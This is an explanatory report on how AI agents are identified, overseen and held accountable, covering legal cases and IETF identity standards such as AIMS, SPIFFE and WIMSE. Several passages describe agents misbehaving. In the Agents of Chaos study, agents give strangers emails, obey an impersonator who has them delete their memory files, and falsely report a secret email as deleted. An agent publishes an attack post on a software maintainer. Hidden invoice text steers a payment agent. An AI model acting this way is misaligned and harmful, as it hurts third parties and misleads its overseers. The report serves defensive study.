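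When an agent uses a credential it has found, its actions can be attributed to the wrong agent. Suppose the invoice agent lacks permission to read an old order, searches a shared folder and finds an API key belonging to the finance department's reporting program. It uses the key, and the purchasing database, which identifies the requester by its key, records the request under the reporting program. The program's owner now has to explain a request she knows nothing about. She might show that her program wasn't running at the time. The invoice agent's log, if it is complete, would show it opening the file that contained the key.

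Storing private keys in a secure chip makes them harder to leave in a shared folder. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this protection where it is available but don't require it. It wouldn't help with older systems that accept only API keys.

### *Agents of Chaos*

An agent also has to establish who is giving it instructions, or its records may name the wrong person. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied this in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), using agents that had their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had a human owner and ran on a separate virtual machine, where it could execute commands and edit its own instructions. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, with either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 as the model. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

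The agents carried out most requests from strangers unless the requests looked plainly harmful. One researcher, claiming to be short of time, got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine others. A different agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked for the email instead. A mail server's log of these incidents would record an agent reading its own mailbox with its own credentials, so tracing the action to the stranger who requested it would require the chat records.

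A researcher changed his Discord display name to Chris, the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where he and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that his user ID was not the owner's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted him as Chris. At his request, it deleted the files holding its memory and its records of the people it had dealt with, and gave him administrative control. An investigator relying on display names would have blamed the owner, and some of the evidence would have been gone. Recording the permanent user ID in a log the agent couldn't delete would have addressed both problems.

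Outsiders can also change the evidence after an agent has read it. One outsider persuaded an agent to store a link to rules that they could edit at any time, and the agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. Anyone who opened the link a week later might have found harmless rules. To answer the fifth question, the company needs a copy of the text as the agent read it.

Agents also made false reports about their own work. One had agreed to delete a confidential email but had no tool for deleting emails. It reset its local email program and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues warn that such reports are worse than ordinary wrong answers from a chatbot, because people and other agents may act on them.

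The study doesn't show how often these failures happen, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, gave the agents far more freedom than a careful company would, and used early-stage software. The agents also resisted some attacks. But a single false report is enough to show that an agent's account of its actions needs checking against another system.

### An attack on a software maintainer

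In February 2026, an agent with its own accounts publicly attacked a stranger, and nobody knew who was running it. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, had used the account crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub to propose a small change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

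In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), his series of posts about the incident, Shambaugh reports from the account's public activity that it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that an agent was operating the account on its own. It is weaker evidence about who wanted the attack, since a person could have sent the agent an instruction at any point during that time.

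He asked the agent's owner to come forward and prove ownership by sending him a unique code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The operator had published a statement on the agent's blog, which showed that they controlled the blog but not that the statement was true.

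According to the operator, the agent ran on an isolated machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's instruction file included "Don't stand down", but the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. The agent was allowed to edit the file, so either of them could have written that line.

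Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These estimates are his alone, and he was the target, but he gives evidence for each possibility. For example, the agent worked too fast for a person and later apologised, which suggests autonomy, while the operator waited six days to come forward and has never been identified.

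The agent's separate accounts made its actions easy to collect, and GitHub's records didn't depend on the operator's honesty. But the accounts weren't tied to a known person, and the public record doesn't show which model wrote the post or what prompted it. A dated history of the instruction file, kept by someone other than the operator, would have shown when the line appeared and might have helped establish who added it.

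### The privacy of detailed logs

Answering the fifth question requires recording a lot of other people's information. A complete log of the invoice agent's context would include everything the clerk typed and every email the agent opened in the shared mailbox, some with suppliers' bank details or an employee's home address. The clerk might reasonably worry that her manager would use the log to measure how quickly she works. A thief who broke into the log would find much of the company's confidential information in one place.

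One reply is to record less. Zhao recommends that an independent log contain only the fields needed to check a particular claim. In Zhao's email example, the mail system keeps a hash of each attachment, which can confirm that a file is the one the agent sent without revealing its contents. But if the company keeps only the hash of Alder's invoice and loses the invoice itself, nobody will find the hidden text. Hashes also protect short pieces of information poorly, because someone can hash every possible eight-digit account number until one matches.

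The company could keep the full text for a limited time. Deleting an old entry from a tamper-evident log would break the chain, so *aiAuthZ* computes each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself. The system can then erase the text, mark the entry as redacted and record the erasure as a new entry, and the chain will still pass its check. The remaining record shows that the agent made a request and whether the system allowed it. It may also still identify the clerk, so erasing the text may not remove all her personal data.

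The right period depends on how long it takes people to notice mistakes. Alder complained after ten days, but a supplier that reconciles its accounts once a year might take much longer. The company could keep the full text for 90 days and the basic entries for several years, and keep the text longer if somebody disputes a payment. But it could not then answer the fifth question for most complaints that arrive after three months.

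Restricting access reduces the risk during that period. The finance manager could see the basic entries for the agent she owns, but opening the stored emails would require a specific dispute and a second person's approval. The system should log every time someone opens them. The invoice agent shouldn't be able to read the archive, since a prompt injection could otherwise direct it to the company's old emails.

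## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the investigator finds hidden text in Alder's invoice, so the company knows how $4,200 reached a fraudster. It still has to decide who should answer for the loss. Asking who was responsible can mean asking who caused the loss, whose job it was to watch the agent, who has to pay, or who can fix the problem. Each question can have a different answer, so two people can give different names without disagreeing.

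### Four kinds of responsibility

People or organisations cause an outcome if something they did, or failed to do, contributed to it. An overseer is assigned to watch the agent and deal with problems, whoever caused them. Legal liability means a court could order somebody to pay compensation or a penalty. Some people can repair the damage or prevent a repeat, and they may have had nothing to do with the original mistake.

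In the Alder case, responsibility might fall as follows. The vendor here is the company that sold the payment system.

| | Cause | Oversight | Legal liability | Ability to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk (user) | Asked the agent to pay the invoice | Only of invoices the agent can't match | Probably none to Alder | Can report the payment to the bank |
| Finance manager (owner) | Let the agent schedule payments | Yes | Probably none to Alder, but she answers to the company | Can suspend the agent |
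| Company (employer) | Ran the agent without a check on account numbers | Has to give the owner time and authority | Probably still owes Alder $4,200 | Can pay Alder and add the check |
| Vendor | Sold a system that accepts a different account for one payment | None | Depends on its contract | Can change the system for all its customers |
| Model developer | Trained a model that followed the hidden text | None over this agent | Depends on its contract and local law | Can train the model to resist such text |

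The fraudster contributed most to the loss and would also be liable, but will probably never pay, so the company will most likely bear the loss. Paying a fraudster doesn't normally settle a debt to somebody else. If the fraudster sent the invoice from Alder's mailbox, the company might argue that Alder should share the loss.

The clerk helped cause the payment, though she did nothing careless. The finance manager was overseeing the agent but may never have seen the payment. A company that confuses cause with oversight may blame the clerk because her name is on the token. The developer who built the agent could perhaps prevent the next such payment with an afternoon's work, by having the payment system reject any account that doesn't match the supplier's saved details. Whoever is accountable has to explain an action, correct it and bear its consequences, which works badly if that person has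 no power to correct it.

### How separate identities affect accountability

One argument for separate identities is that they strengthen accountability by making an agent's acts visible. The payment carries the agent's name, which the company's register links to the finance manager. If the payment had been made under the clerk's login, she would have had no reason to look into it. She knows that the agent's mistakes will be traced to her, so she has a reason to choose its permissions carefully.

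Giving agents their own identities mostly makes their acts visible, although a stolen or borrowed key can still put the wrong name in the records. It is less certain that a visible act can be traced to a person. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer had its own accounts, but its operator is still anonymous. It is plausible that people take more care when others can trace mistakes to them, but only if they have some control over the result.

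The opposing argument is that a separate identity puts a program's name where a person's name used to be. The clerk can say the agent made the payment, the finance manager can say she never saw it, and the developer can blame the model. Nobody can discipline the agent, so blaming it gives everyone an excuse.

People do make the excuse that the agent did it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected a version of it from an airline whose chatbot had misinformed a customer. But people can make the excuse whether or not the agent has its own identity. If the agent had used the clerk's login, she would still have said that the agent did it, correctly but with less evidence.

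The excuse "the agent did it" may be correct about the cause, but it doesn't establish who was overseeing the agent or who has to pay Alder. A separate identity makes the agent's role easier to prove, which protects the clerk. It helps the finance manager avoid questions only if the company stops asking once it has found the agent's name. Both arguments therefore support linking every agent to a person.

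### What a named owner needs

Many organisations try to make someone accountable for what each agent does by requiring it to have a named human owner. Typing a name into a field is enough to comply, but whether the rule achieves anything depends on what the owner knows, what she can do and how much time she has.

The finance manager needs to know what the agent is for, which systems it can change, whose text it reads and what a normal week of payments looks like, but not how a language model works. She also needs to know that the payment system accepts a different account for a single payment, or she wouldn't think to ask for those payments to be checked. The developer knew the system allowed this when he connected the agent, so he should have told her.

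The owner of an agent needs the power to suspend it immediately, refuse it new permissions and have the developer make changes. If she can only file a request with the IT department and wait, she is more of a contact person than an owner. Her most important power may be to refuse to own an agent she considers unsafe, provided the company doesn't then assign it to someone more willing.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives of public companies to personally certify that they have designed internal controls and evaluated their effectiveness. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, points out that it is unclear whether an AI agent's operating parameters would satisfy that requirement. A chief financial officer who signs this certification would want the agents' owners to know what their agents can do.

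### One owner and 200 agents

Time is the hardest of the three to provide. Suppose the company expands until one person owns 200 agents, each of which takes 50 consequential actions a day, such as payments or changes to orders. The owner checks 1% of them and spends two minutes on each:

200 agents × 50 actions = 10,000 actions a day

1% of 10,000 = 100 checks

100 checks × 2 minutes = 200 minutes

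She would spend three hours and twenty minutes a day on checks and still leave 9,900 actions unchecked. Checking all 10,000 would take 20,000 minutes, a full day's work for about 42 people.

A random sample of 1% has only a 1% chance of including any one bad payment. If the same fault affects *k* actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99^*k*:

| Actions with the fault | Chance that the sample includes one |
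|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |

Random checks therefore work reasonably well for finding recurring faults but poorly for finding isolated ones. The owner also has to recognise a fault when she sees it. The Alder payment went to a familiar supplier for the correct amount, so she would have had to compare the account numbers to notice anything wrong.

At these rates each agent takes an average of one minute of its owner's day, so an owner who can spare half an hour should have no more than 30 agents. She could manage more by choosing which actions to check. If 40 of the 10,000 actions were payments to unfamiliar accounts, she could check all of them in 80 minutes, and the Alder payment would be among them. A rule in the payment system that blocked such payments would take even less of her time. But targeted checks and rules cover only the dangers somebody has thought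 of, so she should keep checking a small random sample as well.

A manager of 200 employees doesn't check all their work. She relies on supervisors, and on employees to report their own mistakes and each other's. The owner of 200 agents doesn't check all their work either, but has less help of this kind. Agents in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues reported success when they had failed. Copies of one agent are also likely to miss the same mistakes.

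### Owners as scapegoats

An owner in that position had a 1% chance of seeing the Alder payment, but her name is in the register. The company could dismiss her, assure Alder that it had dealt with the problem, and leave the payment system as it was. No one would question the executives who gave one person 200 agents. If companies use the rule this way, naming an owner is worse than having none, because blaming her ends the search for the real cause.

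One reply is to hold the owner accountable only for decisions that were hers to make. Suppose she asked in October for a rule that accounts must match, and the chief financial officer refused because it would delay payments. He should answer for the result. But if the developer told her about the gap and she ignored his message for a month, it is fair to blame her. To tell these cases apart, the company has to keep a record of requests and refusals, which the people who refused may not want to do.

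Another reply is that ownership is an internal arrangement, so the company, not the owner, still has to pay Alder. The owner's savings are then safe, but she could still lose her job.

The company could also choose more senior owners, who can refuse agents without fearing for their careers. But senior people usually know less about the daily work and may not notice an odd payment. Microsoft's division between business sponsors and technical owners is one way to combine authority with knowledge, though each may assume the other is watching.

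Making the whole company accountable instead of a named owner would not hurt Alder, which has a claim against the company anyway, but nobody in particular would have to respond to an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The scapegoat objection is a good reason to limit the number of agents per owner and to write down the owner's powers, but a weaker reason to abolish named owners. If the only thing a company changes after an incident is the owner, she was probably a scapegoat.

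### Electronic agents in US law

When companies began to trade by computer, some lawyers doubted that programs could make valid contracts, because a program isn't a legal person and can't intend to agree to anything. One suggested solution was to treat such programs as legal persons.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states, treats electronic agents as tools. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that initiates actions or responds to electronic records without review by an individual. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. According to the official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from the way people program and use the machine, and the Act's attribution rule prevents anyone from attributing a record to a machine instead of to the person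 operating or programming it.

A model law has force only in states that enact it, and 49 of the 50 states have enacted this one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Massachusetts, for example, has the same rule on automated contracts in *Section 14* of its version. Under a federal provision in the U.S. Code, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

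Suppose the company sets up another agent to buy office supplies, and the agent orders 1,000 boxes of paper from Alder instead of 100. The company can't cancel the contract merely because no employee read the order, but it might be able to cancel under the ordinary law of mistake.

The Act lets individuals withdraw from a transaction if they make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent offers no chance to correct it. For example, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can withdraw if they report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and have not benefited from them. According to the comments, this gives companies a reason to add a confirmation screen. The right doesn't cover mistakes the agent makes.

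The law therefore settles that a company can bind itself through a program, but it is less clear about programs that do things nobody expected. The comments assume that an electronic agent can act only within its preset programming. They acknowledge that AI might one day change this, and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court might have to decide, for example, whether an order counts as the company's own if a stranger's hidden text caused the agent to place it. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, published by the AAA-ICDR, which arbitrates commercial disputes, asks what happens when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. If the company didn't keep records of these things, no statute can supply the explanation.

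The Act would be little help with the Alder payment in any case, because it leaves electronic fund transfers to separate rules.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Moffatt booked a flight, but the airline's employees later said that customers couldn't apply after booking. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024.

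According to Lenczner Slaght, a Canadian law firm, Air Canada's main defence was that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was still part of Air Canada's website. The well-known version of the defence is therefore partly the tribunal's interpretation, and the airline may not have put it so bluntly.

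Moffatt still had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that it was reasonable to rely on it, and that relying on it caused a loss. A customer who relied on an obviously absurd promise might fail to prove that the reliance was reasonable.

The decision is a clear example of a company answering for its chatbot, but other courts don't have to follow it. Apparently neither side presented evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who designed it. The decision therefore offers no guidance on whether the airline could recover its loss from a vendor. The chatbot only gave information, so the tribunal didn't have to consider a system that moves money or signs contracts.

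### California's AB 316

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which legislators passed as AB 316, limits how defendants can respond to civil lawsuits alleging that AI caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and that some AI developers had tried to use this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists the state's labour federation among the supporters, and the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

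The rule removes one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If Alder sued in California for negligence, it would still have to show that somebody had failed to take ordinary care. The company could reply that the fraudster caused the loss, or that the model's developer was partly at fault. The developer could reply that the company should never have let an agent pay unfamiliar accounts. The statute expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

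Defendants could still use part of the excuse by arguing that the agent's action was unforeseeable, since "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" is close to "the agent did this by itself". The argument would be weak in the Alder case, because hidden instructions are a familiar kind of attack and the company could have guarded against them. It would be stronger if an agent did something that no one had seen before, and courts will have to decide how far the statute allows it. The ban also applies only to lawsuits, so managers can still blame the agent within the company.

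### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU instead sets duties in advance for organisations that use certain AI systems. The AI Act calls these organisations deployers, and Article 26 requires those using high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

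These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26. For AI in certain regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

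Article 26 comes closer than the American rules to describing what an owner needs. It requires overseers to have competence and training, which provide knowledge, and authority, which is a form of power. It also requires "support", which could reasonably include time, but it doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have. A company that assigned one well-trained person to 200 high-risk agents might claim to comply, and regulators would have to decide whether that counts as oversight.

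These duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent even after 2027, because paying suppliers isn't on the list of sensitive uses, but they would apply to an agent that screens job applicants. Article 26 doesn't determine who compensates a victim, so an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected would have to seek damages under other laws.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has issued guidance specifically for agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 announcement by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The guidance applies to companies that build their own agents and to those that use someone else's, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Mode AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

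Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists four steps organisations should take: assessing the risks and limiting agents' powers, making humans accountable at critical points, using technical controls throughout an agent's life, and helping users act responsibly through transparency and training.

When an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, accountability at critical points is more practical than accountability for every action. For the invoice agent, the first payment to an unfamiliar account would be an obvious critical point. A clerk who approves that payment answers for her decision, if she had the information to make it. Somebody also has to answer for the choice of critical points, and the agent's owner is a natural choice. If the owner had forgotten to include payments to changed accounts, the clerk would never have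 received a request about Alder.

The framework is voluntary. The law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The framework gives Alder no new right to compensation, though a lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Legal personhood

None of these rules makes an agent a legal person, meaning an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and be sued. Having an account called "invoice-agent" doesn't make the agent a legal person either, so Alder can't sue it.

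The A-corp is one proposal for a form of legal personhood. When victims can't recover anything from the humans behind an agent, a legal entity with its own money would give them someone to sue.

Pope Leo XIV opposed personhood for machines in a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* quotes him as saying, "Machines are tools, not persons." He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity".

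Ordinary companies can be faceless too, but people sue them successfully because they usually have money or insurance. The Pope's objection is strongest against an agent that has neither and whose creators can no longer be sued. A law could avoid this problem by keeping the humans liable as well. Personhood would then add little for most victims, who could already sue the humans, but it might help when the humans have disappeared and the agent still holds money.

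The Pope also wanted the people who developed agents to be clearly responsible for the agents' actions, according to AFPBB News (2026), the Japanese site of the news agency AFP. Under American contract law, responsibility falls first on whoever uses the agent. For the Alder payment, the American approach seems fairer, because the model's developer had never heard of Alder and the company chose to let the agent pay unfamiliar accounts. But if the same hidden text worked on the model at a thousand companies, the model's developer would be in the best position to fix the problem.

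## Proposed standards for agents inside an organisation

The finance manager can answer for the invoice agent only if the company's systems can identify it, limit the authority delegated to it, stop it and reconstruct what it did. The company buys its mail server, purchasing database and payment system from different vendors, so all of these systems would need compatible ways to identify the agent. Several groups have proposed standards for this.

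An IETF working group has adopted one of the proposals, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The draft centres on the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a list of the jobs that somebody has to do before an agent can safely use other systems, with an existing or emerging standard for most of them. AIMS is not a product or a new protocol. Different systems can do different jobs. For example, a company's cloud provider could issue the agent's credentials while the company's own login service handles authorization.

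| Component | What it does | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Names the agent | A name that no other agent in the company has |
| Credential | Ties a cryptographic key to the name | A certificate that expires in an hour |
| Provisioning | Checks the program, then issues and renews the credential | Confirms that the approved version is running on the finance server |
| Authentication | Proves to other systems that the agent holds the key | The agent signs its request to the payment system |
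| Authorization | Determines what the agent may do | A token for scheduling payments |
| Monitoring and remediation | Records actions and reduces access when the risk changes | Log entries, and suspension after an alert |
| Policy | Sets the rules for everything above | No payment over $20,000 |
| Compliance | Compares practice with the policy | A quarterly audit of the logs |

The first six components form a stack in which each layer depends on the ones before it. For example, if anyone in the company could obtain a credential for "invoice-agent", log entries under that name would be weak evidence of what that agent did. Policy and compliance apply to the whole stack.

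### SPIFFE and WIMSE

For the lowest layers, AIMS relies on SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIFFE is a widely used way of giving running programs names and credentials without anyone having to copy a password into each program. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address:

```
spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent
```

The first part, "company.example", is the trust domain, within which systems accept credentials from the same issuer. The rest identifies one program in that domain.

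When the invoice agent starts, it has no credential to prove its identity. A SPIFFE service therefore gathers evidence from the platform the agent runs on, such as which server it is on, and compares it with the company's rules. If the evidence matches, the service issues a short-lived credential with a fresh key, and it replaces both before they expire. The developer never has to put a permanent secret in a configuration file, which is one of the practices NIST criticised in August.

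WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is the IETF working group that adopted AIMS. API Evangelist, a website about APIs, says the group is trying to standardise the SPIFFE model, extend it beyond one implementation and specify the messages that SPIFFE left to each user. A SPIFFE name already counts as a WIMSE identifier, so a company that uses SPIFFE wouldn't have to rename its programs.

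*Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. A hundred copies of the invoice agent can therefore be one workload with one name.

Unlike SPIFFE, WIMSE is not mature. According to API Evangelist, its architecture document has been through eight revisions since April 2024, and none of the group's drafts has become an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes finished standards. A company that adopts AIMS today would rely on some documents that may still change.

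### Proving possession of the key

The agent can use its key in two ways. With mutual TLS, the agent and the payment system exchange certificates when they open an encrypted connection. This works well if they connect directly. But many companies send traffic through a gateway that ends one encrypted connection and starts another, so the payment system receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's.

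The agent can avoid that problem by signing each request, because the signature passes through the gateway with it. But an attacker who captures a signed request to pay Alder $4,200 could send it again, and the signature would still be valid. Kasselman and colleagues list the usual defences: a short expiry time, the name of the intended recipient, and a unique number that lets the payment system reject repeats.

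A signature also protects only the parts of the request it covers. In one of the methods they recommend, one field covers only the path (the part of the address after the server's name), although its name suggests that it covers the whole request. If the agent signed only that field, an attacker could redirect the request to another server or change a request to read a record into a request to delete it.

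### API keys and the language model

Kasselman and colleagues object to static API keys partly because anyone who holds one can use it. The same is true of one type of SPIFFE credential that AIMS accepts, but that credential names the agent and expires soon. The better arguments against static keys are therefore that they don't identify the agent and they last too long.

The draft rejects these keys in a note rather than in a formal requirement, and it lets an agent exchange its main credential for one that an older system accepts. If the payment system accepts only a permanent API key, the company could keep the key in a gateway. The invoice agent would authenticate to the gateway with its short-lived credential, and the gateway would add the key to the request. The payment system would still receive only the key, so the company would need the gateway's log to find out which agent had paid.

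The ban on giving credentials to the language model, by contrast, is a formal requirement. It covers the agent's own key and any credentials for its tools. A developer could easily break it by accident. For example, if the agent's key is in a file on its machine and one of its tools is a command line, an instruction hidden in an email could lead the model to request that file, and the program would then add the file's contents to the model's context.

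To comply, the company has to keep the key somewhere the agent's tools can't read, such as a separate program that signs requests. Bu's distinction between the planner and the component that uses credentials fits this design. The ban would not have helped in the Alder case, because the fraudster never needed the key.

### Approvals that the payment system requests

AIMS relies on OAuth for delegated authority. Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, acknowledges that existing standards don't handle approval in the middle of a task very well. The closest method relies on the agent to ask for approval, so an agent fooled by a forged invoice may not ask.

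A newer draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, would let the payment system start the process instead. With the Alder invoice, it could work like this:

1. The agent asks the payment system to send $4,200 to the account ending in 6619.
2. The payment system finds that Alder's saved account is different, and returns a signed challenge instead of paying.
3. The agent passes the challenge to an app, which presents it to the authorization server.
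4. The server asks the clerk. If she approves, it issues a token that works only for this transaction.

This would suit the invoice agent well, because the decision to involve a person wouldn't depend on the model. But somebody still has to write the rule that triggers the challenge, and the request on the clerk's phone has to show the changed account number.

### Stopping an agent under AIMS

AIMS uses Shared Signals to notify other systems that an agent has lost its access. A system that receives such a signal must enforce it "without undue delay" and stop relying on stored tokens that are no longer valid. But AIMS makes subscribing to the signals optional, so a payment system that has never subscribed could, without breaking this rule, keep accepting the invoice agent's token until it expires. The draft also doesn't define "undue delay", which could matter a great deal to a company whose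 agent makes 30 payments a minute.

The existing signals were designed mainly for people's accounts. *Workload Identity Security Events*, a proposal by Lombardo and three co-authors, would add messages about programs, such as when a program changes its credential or the company stops trusting it. If the payment system supported these messages, it wouldn't have to treat the invoice agent's account like an employee's.

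### What AIMS leaves to each organisation

Kasselman and colleagues leave three large tasks outside their draft. One is turning a mission into permissions, which they expect to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access. They don't specify who should do the planning or check the result, so a company could follow AIMS and still leave the planning to the agent's own model.

They also leave out a format for policies and criteria for compliance. These vary between companies, industries and countries, and it would be inappropriate for the IETF to set, for example, one payment limit for every finance department. But a shared format would still leave each company free to set its own rules, and the company could change payment systems without rewriting its rules for the invoice agent. The draft calls only for policies to have version numbers, be open to review and work consistently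 across the systems involved.

Auditors are supposed to compare an agent's recorded behaviour with the company's own policy, so a company whose policy lets an invoice agent pay any amount to anyone could pass its audit. If a vendor advertises that it complies with AIMS, a customer should still ask to see the policy.

### From individual draft to working group

Lombardo traces AIMS to an IETF meeting in Montreal, where several groups were working separately on agent identity and kept reinventing basic parts such as token formats. He and Kasselman concluded that the industry had "an assembly gap", not a shortage of standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) announced the first version of AIMS on 2 March 2026. Its four authors worked for Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud division, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Authors from OpenAI and Okta joined later.

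The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records broad support and one substantial criticism. Yaron Sheffer wanted the group to take on the work but thought the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". He couldn't tell whether a company could use the WIMSE standards alone or would need OAuth for essential parts. Kasselman replied that organisations often have several authorization systems and that the draft should leave room for them. That is true, but a company setting up its first agent still needs to know which standards it can leave out.

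In Vienna in July, the authors asked the group to adopt the draft. The IETF's notes list several supporters and one participant who opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions. Another participant doubted that all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. The distinction matters because the case for reusing workload standards depends on agents resembling workloads. An agent on an employee's laptop, for example, has no cloud platform to confirm its identity. In June the authors had suggested using the software that companies use to manage employees' devices for such cases.

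The last individual version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft is dated 6 July. By 9 September the working group had adopted it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption gives the group, rather than the original authors alone, control of the text. It doesn't make AIMS a standard, and the group can still change any part of it.

Lombardo supports AIMS by citing the methods OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake use to avoid static keys, but one of the group's chairs observed in Vienna that these methods differ. Companies can evidently combine existing standards without waiting for a new protocol, but their systems may not work together even if they combine the same standards.

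### Many agents on one platform

Suppose the company rents a platform on which any employee can create an agent. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, explains that these agents usually end up sharing one credential because the employee who creates an agent typically lacks permission to set up credentials in the payment system, and nobody wants to ask an administrator each time.

Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* adapts AIMS to this situation. An administrator tells the payment system's authorization server once that it should trust the company's area on the platform. Whenever an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement about it:

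```
{
  "iss": "https://company.agents.platform.example",
  "sub": "agent-7f3d9a2e",
  "name": "Invoice Agent",
  "groups": ["finance"],
  "roles": ["payments"],
  "iat": 1796652000,
  "exp": 1796652300
}
```

The authorization server checks the signature and exchanges the statement for an access token. The "sub" field contains the agent's permanent ID, which stays the same if somebody renames the agent. The payment system grants permissions based on properties such as the role, so an employee can create a second agent for payments without the payment system's administrator having to do anything.

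That convenience moves the decision about which agents to accept from the payment system to the platform. The server has to accept any agent that a trusted platform vouches for, even a new one. Anyone who can create an agent with the role "payments" can therefore create a new identity with access to the company's money. The company would need to control who can assign that role at least as carefully as it controls accounts in the payment system.

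To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements about it. The agent may keep its access for a while:

remaining access ≤ remaining life of the statement + life of the access token

The statement above lasts 300 seconds, as in Carleton's example. If access tokens last an hour, the agent could keep paying invoices for up to 65 minutes after its retirement. Carleton recommends choosing these lifetimes with the delay in mind, and notes that the authorization server does not yet receive a signal when an agent is permanently retired. The company also has to find new owners for any documents the agent owned.

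Carleton calls the draft early and exploratory, and many of its sections are placeholders. The draft covers only agents that act on their own authority, so it would apply to the invoice agent's nightly run but not to a payment the agent makes on the clerk's behalf.

### Two proposals named AAuth

Two other proposals, developed independently, are both called AAuth. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, distinguishes them by their relationship to OAuth. Dick Hardt, the editor of the original OAuth 2.0 framework, has proposed an AAuth protocol that is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have proposed a different AAuth that would extend OAuth. If a vendor tells the finance manager that its payment system supports AAuth, she should ask whether it means Hardt's protocol or Rosenberg and White's.

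The choice between combining standards, extending one and designing a new protocol affects how much a company has to replace. The invoice agent and every system it calls would have to support a new protocol, and the company would have to run the old and new methods side by side until all the vendors had added that support. An extension to OAuth can require far fewer changes. Carleton's proposal, for example, changes only the step where the authorization server issues tokens, and the payment system can go on accepting the same kind of token.

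Lombardo objects to new protocols because they discard about two decades of tested work, so their designers have to solve the same problems again. A new credential format, for instance, would need its own methods for expiry, renewal and revocation, and each could contain mistakes already found and fixed in OAuth.

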